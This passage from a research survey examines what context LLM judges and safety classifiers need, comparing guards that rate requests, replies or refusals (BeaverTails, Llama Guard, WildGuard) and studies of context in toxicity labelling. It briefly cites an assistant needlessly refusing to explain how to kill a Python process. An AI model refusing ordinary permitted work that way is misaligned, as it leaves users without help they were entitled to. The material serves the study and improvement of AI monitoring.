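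The figures measure agreement, not accuracy. On three of the answers, the candidate reached the right conclusion but didn't cite the decisive section of the law. One human examiner gave these answers 1 or 2 out of 10, while the other two gave them 6 to 8. The regulation doesn't specify how serious the omission is, so both readings are defensible. The three LLM judges gave scores between 5.5 and 7. None of the judges in a larger panel of 26 consistently scored as low as the strict examiner.

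The judges therefore agreed on cases that none of their inputs could settle. They seem to have made similar assumptions about the missing information, and a developer could easily mistake their agreement for evidence that the grade was correct. A more capable judge wouldn't solve this problem. The exam board would have to decide how many marks to deduct for a missing citation and add that rule to the regulation.

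### Earlier turns of a conversation

A judge may need the earlier messages in a conversation to make sense of the latest one. If a user writes "Use the second one, but for six people", a judge that sees only this message and the reply can't tell whether the assistant adapted the right recipe. If the user mentioned a nut allergy several messages earlier, the judge also needs that message to recognize that a recipe with almonds is dangerous.

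The best evidence on this question comes mostly from trained reward models, not LLM judges. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski kept only the last user message in the test described earlier, the final response's score changed by more than half a standard deviation for all seventeen models.

This shows that the history affects the score, but not that it makes the score more accurate. Researchers could measure accuracy by comparing the scores with ratings from people who had read the whole conversation, looking separately at replies that depend on an earlier turn. Without that evidence, a judge of multi-turn replies should probably still see the history, because the developer can't know in advance which earlier detail will matter.

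### When a system acts on the judge's feedback

A judge that lacks information can do more damage if another model revises its work based on the judge's feedback. Kumar and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash write feedback on responses by small Llama and Qwen models, which then revised them. Programs checked the results, rather than another LLM judge. The table shows the percentage of instructions followed or answers correct after one revision.

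| Feedback | IFEval instructions | Factual questions | GSM8K maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 84 | 77 | 88 |
| Judge without the needed material | 70 | 73 | 85 |
| No feedback, only told to revise | 87 | 74 | 69 |
| Judge with the needed material | 88 | 78 | 86 |
| Accurate report from the checking program | 90 | 81 | 91 |

The clearest harm was on IFEval, where the judge saw the response but not the task. Its feedback led the models to fix 90 unmet requirements and break 331 that they had already met. When the models were only told to revise, they fixed 98 and broke 56. The judge had wrongly reported more than half of the 331 as unmet, and the rest broke as a side effect of other edits. In a smaller experiment with three rounds of feedback, the share of requirements met fell from 85 percent to 73, then 71, then 68.

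Few developers would hide the whole task from a judge, but they might easily leave out the system prompt, a developer's standing instructions to a chatbot. Kumar and colleagues simulated this omission on 300 responses by removing all the formatting, length and similar requirements from the user's request before showing it to the judge. The judge's feedback still lowered the share of requirements met by 8 points, and the result was 14 points worse than with no feedback. They added this test after their planned experiments and got nearly the same result in two repeats.

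The evidence against the judge is weaker on the other two tasks. On factual questions, the judge saw the question but not the supporting facts, and final accuracy was about the same as with no feedback. On maths, the judge's feedback did far less harm than telling the model to revise without giving a reason, which led the model to change many correct solutions.

The right material wasn't always enough, either. Gemini was shown the maths problems (fourth row of the table), but its feedback still slightly lowered accuracy. When Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced Gemini, its feedback improved results by 7 points on instructions, 16 on factual questions and 6 on maths if it had the needed material, and lowered them by 9, 7 and 4 points if it didn't.

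## Should a safety classifier score the request, the reply or both?

A safety classifier, often called a guard, labels the text in a conversation as safe or harmful. Chatbot operators use guards to block text, and researchers use them to measure how often a language model misbehaves. The builder has to choose both what the guard reads and what it rates, because a guard can read the request only as context for rating the reply. Here are some made-up exchanges, the last based on an example from the WildGuard project described below.

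| Request | Reply | Harmful request? | Harmful reply? | Refusal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How can I read my sister's diary without her knowing? | I won't help with that, but you could ask her how she is. | Yes | No | Yes |
| When does the library close? | At six, you idiot. | No | Yes | No |
| Can I mix bleach and vinegar to clean the sink? | Yes. | No | Yes | No |
| Can I mix baking soda and vinegar to clean the sink? | Yes. | No | No | No |
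| How do I kill a Python process? | I can't help with violence. | No | No | Yes |

A guard that reads only requests would block the first exchange, although the reply is fine, and miss the second and third. A guard that reads only replies has to treat the two "Yes" replies alike, because only the question shows that one of them is dangerous. That one is about mixing bleach and vinegar, which produces toxic chlorine gas. A guard that reads both has the information it needs, but if it gives a single verdict, its builder must decide whether the first exchange counts as safe.

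### One label for the whole exchange

*BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) labels the question and answer together. Its dataset has 99,734 distinct question-answer pairs, with an average of 3.34 annotations each. Most of the questions come from people trying to provoke bad answers. A pair is labeled safe only if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories, such as privacy violation or self-harm.

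Under the annotation instructions, a good answer can remove the risk of an unsafe question. A plain refusal, which CARP tended to treat as off-topic, can therefore make a pair safe. A harmless-looking answer can also make a pair unsafe. For example, "I agree!" is unsafe after a bigoted statement because it doesn't challenge the bigotry. The label is assigned to the pair, but in practice it rates the answer in light of the question. It doesn't record whether the question was harmful, so it can't be used by itself to train a filter for requests.

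Annotators also need to know the relevant facts. In the instructions, "yes" is an unsafe answer to someone who asks whether eating 4,000 milligrams of salt is safe. But that is 4 grams, less than the World Health Organization's limit of 5 grams a day for adults.

Annotators agreed on the safety label 81.7 percent of the time, compared with about 51 percent expected by chance. They agreed much less often on which of two answers was more harmless (60.9 percent) or more helpful (62.4 percent). At first, they had judged safety and ranked the answers in a single step, but they disagreed with the researchers so often that much of the ranking data was unusable. Agreement rose by about 15 percent when annotators checked the 14 categories first.

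The helpfulness ranking ignores safety, so a detailed plan for a burglary ranks as more helpful than a vague one. Ji and colleagues trained a reward model on these rankings with the Bradley-Terry loss, and a separate cost model on the harmlessness rankings. The cost model's loss is

L = −log σ( C(x, y_h) − C(x, y_s) ) − log σ( z · C(x, y) )

where C is the cost, y_h is the more harmful of two answers and y_s the safer one. The second term applies to each answer separately, with z equal to +1 if the answer is unsafe and −1 if it is safe.

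The first term does not constrain the prompt offset, but the second does, because it makes zero the boundary between safe and unsafe. Suppose an unsafe answer has a cost of 3 and a safe answer to the same question has a cost of 1. The order is right, but the safe answer should be below zero. Subtracting 2 from both costs leaves the first term at 0.127 and reduces the sum of the two answers' second terms from 1.36 to 0.63. On test data, the trained cost model put 95.6 percent of answers on the correct side of zero but ranked only 74.4 percent of pairs correctly.

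The researchers then trained a 7-billion-parameter chat model to increase the reward while limiting the cost. GPT-4 preferred it to the original model for helpfulness in 85.6 percent of comparisons and for harmlessness in 82.6 percent. For a model trained on one combined preference, the figures were 65.1 and 68.6 percent, respectively. The two models were trained with different algorithms, so separating the labels may not explain the whole difference.

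### Separate labels for requests, replies and refusals

*Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) uses one model, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, to classify requests and replies as separate tasks. The instructions specify whether it should assess the user's messages or the assistant's. In one example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the assistant suggests stealing one from a zoo. The paper classes the request as safe but the reply as criminal planning.

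Expert annotators at Meta labelled the request and the reply in 13,997 exchanges and found 6,769 harmful requests and 7,447 harmful replies. At least 678 of the harmful replies must therefore have followed safe requests, so even a perfect request filter would have let them through.

Llama Guard classified requests and replies about equally well. Its area under the precision-recall curve, which measures how well a classifier catches harmful text without raising false alarms, was 0.945 for requests and 0.953 for replies (1 is perfect). OpenAI's moderation tool scored 0.764 and 0.769 on the same data, but it was at a disadvantage because it used a different definition of harm.

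*WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) adds refusal as a third label. A reply's harmfulness doesn't reveal whether the assistant refused, because explaining how to kill a Python process and needlessly refusing to explain it are both harmless. *WildGuard* tests the shortcut of counting every harmless reply as a refusal, and measures the results with F1. F1 combines the share of refusals a classifier finds with the share of its refusal verdicts that are correct. Using Llama Guard 2 to judge harmfulness, the shortcut scored 85.0 on harmful requests but 64.1 when the test also included harmless ones. Searching for stock refusal phrases scored higher on the full test, at 71.0.

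Three people labelled each of the 1,725 exchanges in WildGuard's test set. The table shows their agreement as Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, along with F1 for a model trained on all three types of label and for models trained on one type each.

| Label | Human agreement | F1, three labels | F1, one label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | 0.55 | 88.9 | 89.2 |
| Harmful reply | 0.50 | 75.4 | 74.8 |
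| Refusal | 0.72 | 88.6 | 87.3 |

Harmful replies were the hardest category for both people and models. Learning the three labels together made little difference on this benchmark, but it raised the average F1 for harmful replies on other benchmarks from 76.4 to 82.4.

A request classifier can also learn to react to sensitive words such as "kill". To discourage this, Rao and colleagues included harmless requests that resemble harmful ones in the training data. It isn't clear how much the harmless requests helped. Removing all the artificial direct requests, both harmful and harmless, lowered average F1 for requests on public benchmarks from 86.1 to 83.6 but raised it on WildGuard's own test from 88.9 to 89.8.

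### Guards in 2025 and 2026

Safety classifiers still commonly give the request and the reply separate verdicts. *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark for reasoning models, describes several recent classifiers that assess both. They include PolyGuard, which keeps WildGuard's three labels and was trained on 1.91 million multilingual exchanges, and Alibaba's YuFeng-XGuard, which lets users define their own categories of harm.

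A single small model can handle both tasks. *GLiGuard* (2026) describes a guard with 0.3 billion parameters that averaged an F1 of 87.7 on requests, 1.7 points below the best guard tested. It had the second-highest average on replies. The guard in *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) checks only replies, and a separate guard checks requests before they reach the chatbot. On three benchmarks that label both requests and replies, replies were harder for guards of the same size to classify.

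In the *ThinkGuard* (2025) template, the model receives a request and a reply and must judge whether the conversation is safe. It's unclear how the model should label a harmful request followed by a good refusal. "Unsafe" would be a reasonable label for the conversation, but an operator who used that label to filter replies would block the refusal. The BeaverTails instructions avoid this problem.

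*Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) presents a guard that reads only requests. It must copy out the exact words that make a request unsafe, which makes its verdicts easier to check. But some requests are harmful only as a whole, such as one that asks when a neighbour leaves for work and which of the neighbour's windows doesn't lock.

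An AI agent may cause harm through an action that neither the request nor the final reply mentions. The comparisons in *UniGuard* (2026) therefore include a guard designed to read an agent's whole record of tool use and results.

### What happens when the guard can't see the request?

*SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025) tested guards in English and seven Southeast Asian languages. It compared the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3's verdicts on replies shown with and without the request. The table covers exchanges with harmful requests and counts an error only if the guard had correctly classified the request in a separate step.

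| Error | Request shown | Request hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Flags a harmless reply | 4% | 1% |
| Misses a harmful reply | 16% | 26% |

Tasawong and colleagues conclude that a harmful request leads the guard to flag the reply without analysing it carefully. That would explain the false alarms, but hiding the request reduced the false-alarm rate by only 3 percentage points and raised the rate of missed harm by 10. Some of the extra detections with the request shown may have been lucky, since a guard that flags replies because the request is harmful will often be right. Others may have depended on meaning that only the request supplied. The researchers note that the harm in their data is usually evident from the reply, so hiding the request would probably cause more missed harm with replies like "Yes".

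The guard did much worse on harmful replies to safe requests, misclassifying more than 99 percent of these exchanges, often by labelling both parts safe. The way the researchers labelled the data may explain some of these errors. When annotators had no clear majority, the researchers called the text "sensitive", then counted sensitive requests as safe and sensitive replies as harmful. This group could therefore include exchanges that people found ambiguous.

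The guard's threshold may also be too high. Builders usually flag text when the estimated probability of harm exceeds 0.5, but Llama Guard 3 had its best F1 at a threshold of around 0.1. Lowering the threshold would catch more harmful replies but also raise more false alarms.

### Does context change how people label toxicity?

Research on online comments, where the previous comment corresponds to the request, offers evidence of how much people rely on context. Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020), in *Toxicity Detection*, gave 250 comments from Wikipedia discussions to two groups of annotators, only one of which saw the previous comment and the discussion title. The groups' labels differed for 13 comments (5.2 percent). Nine were labeled toxic only by the group with context, and four only by the group without it.

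Several of the same researchers repeated the comparison on 10,000 comments in *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* (Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2021). They found that 5.3 percent of the labels changed, but this time context mostly made comments seem less toxic. The share of annotators who called a comment toxic fell for 24 percent of comments and rose for 10 percent. Other studies also found effects in both directions. *Graphically Speaking* (2025) describes a study of 8,000 tweets in which showing annotators the earlier messages reduced the share labelled abusive from 18 to 10 percent. In *ModelCitizens* (2025), context made more posts about Muslims, women and Black people seem toxic, but had the opposite effect for posts about other groups.

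Context had a much larger effect in *Hate Speech and Counter Speech Detection* (Yu, Blanco and Hong, 2022), a study of 6,846 Reddit comments. Annotators labelled each comment as hate, neutral or counter-hate (opposing someone else's hate), and 38.3 percent of the labels changed when they saw the previous comment. The researchers had searched for conversations containing hateful words, so the 38.3 percent isn't an estimate for ordinary comments. Counter-hate was especially hard to recognize without context. Of the comments labelled counter-hate in context, annotators who saw only the comment called 55 percent neutral and 19 percent hate. For example, "You're a sick person" looks like an attack until the reader sees the offensive remark it answers.

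All three before-and-after comparisons used different annotators for the two conditions, and none had a second group of annotators work without context. Some labels would have changed anyway because annotators disagree, so the 5 percent figures in particular may overstate the effect of context.

Giving a classifier the previous comment will hardly improve its average accuracy if few labels depend on context. Pavlopoulos and colleagues found no reliable improvement, and Yu and colleagues found a rise in F1 from 0.58 to 0.61 on their more context-dependent data. When Xenos and colleagues gave an existing toxicity classifier the previous comment, it made clearly fewer errors only on comments where context had changed the share of "toxic" votes by at least 20 percentage points. A test on randomly chosen exchanges could therefore show little benefit from giving a guard the request, even if the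 guard needs it to score the few replies whose meaning depends on it.

Researchers now also use language models to label toxicity. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) gives Claude models the earlier comment as context but instructs them to rate only the reply. Someone building a safety classifier could use similar instructions to keep a harmful request from counting against a good refusal, although Llama Guard 3's false alarms suggest that a model won't always judge the reply separately from the request.
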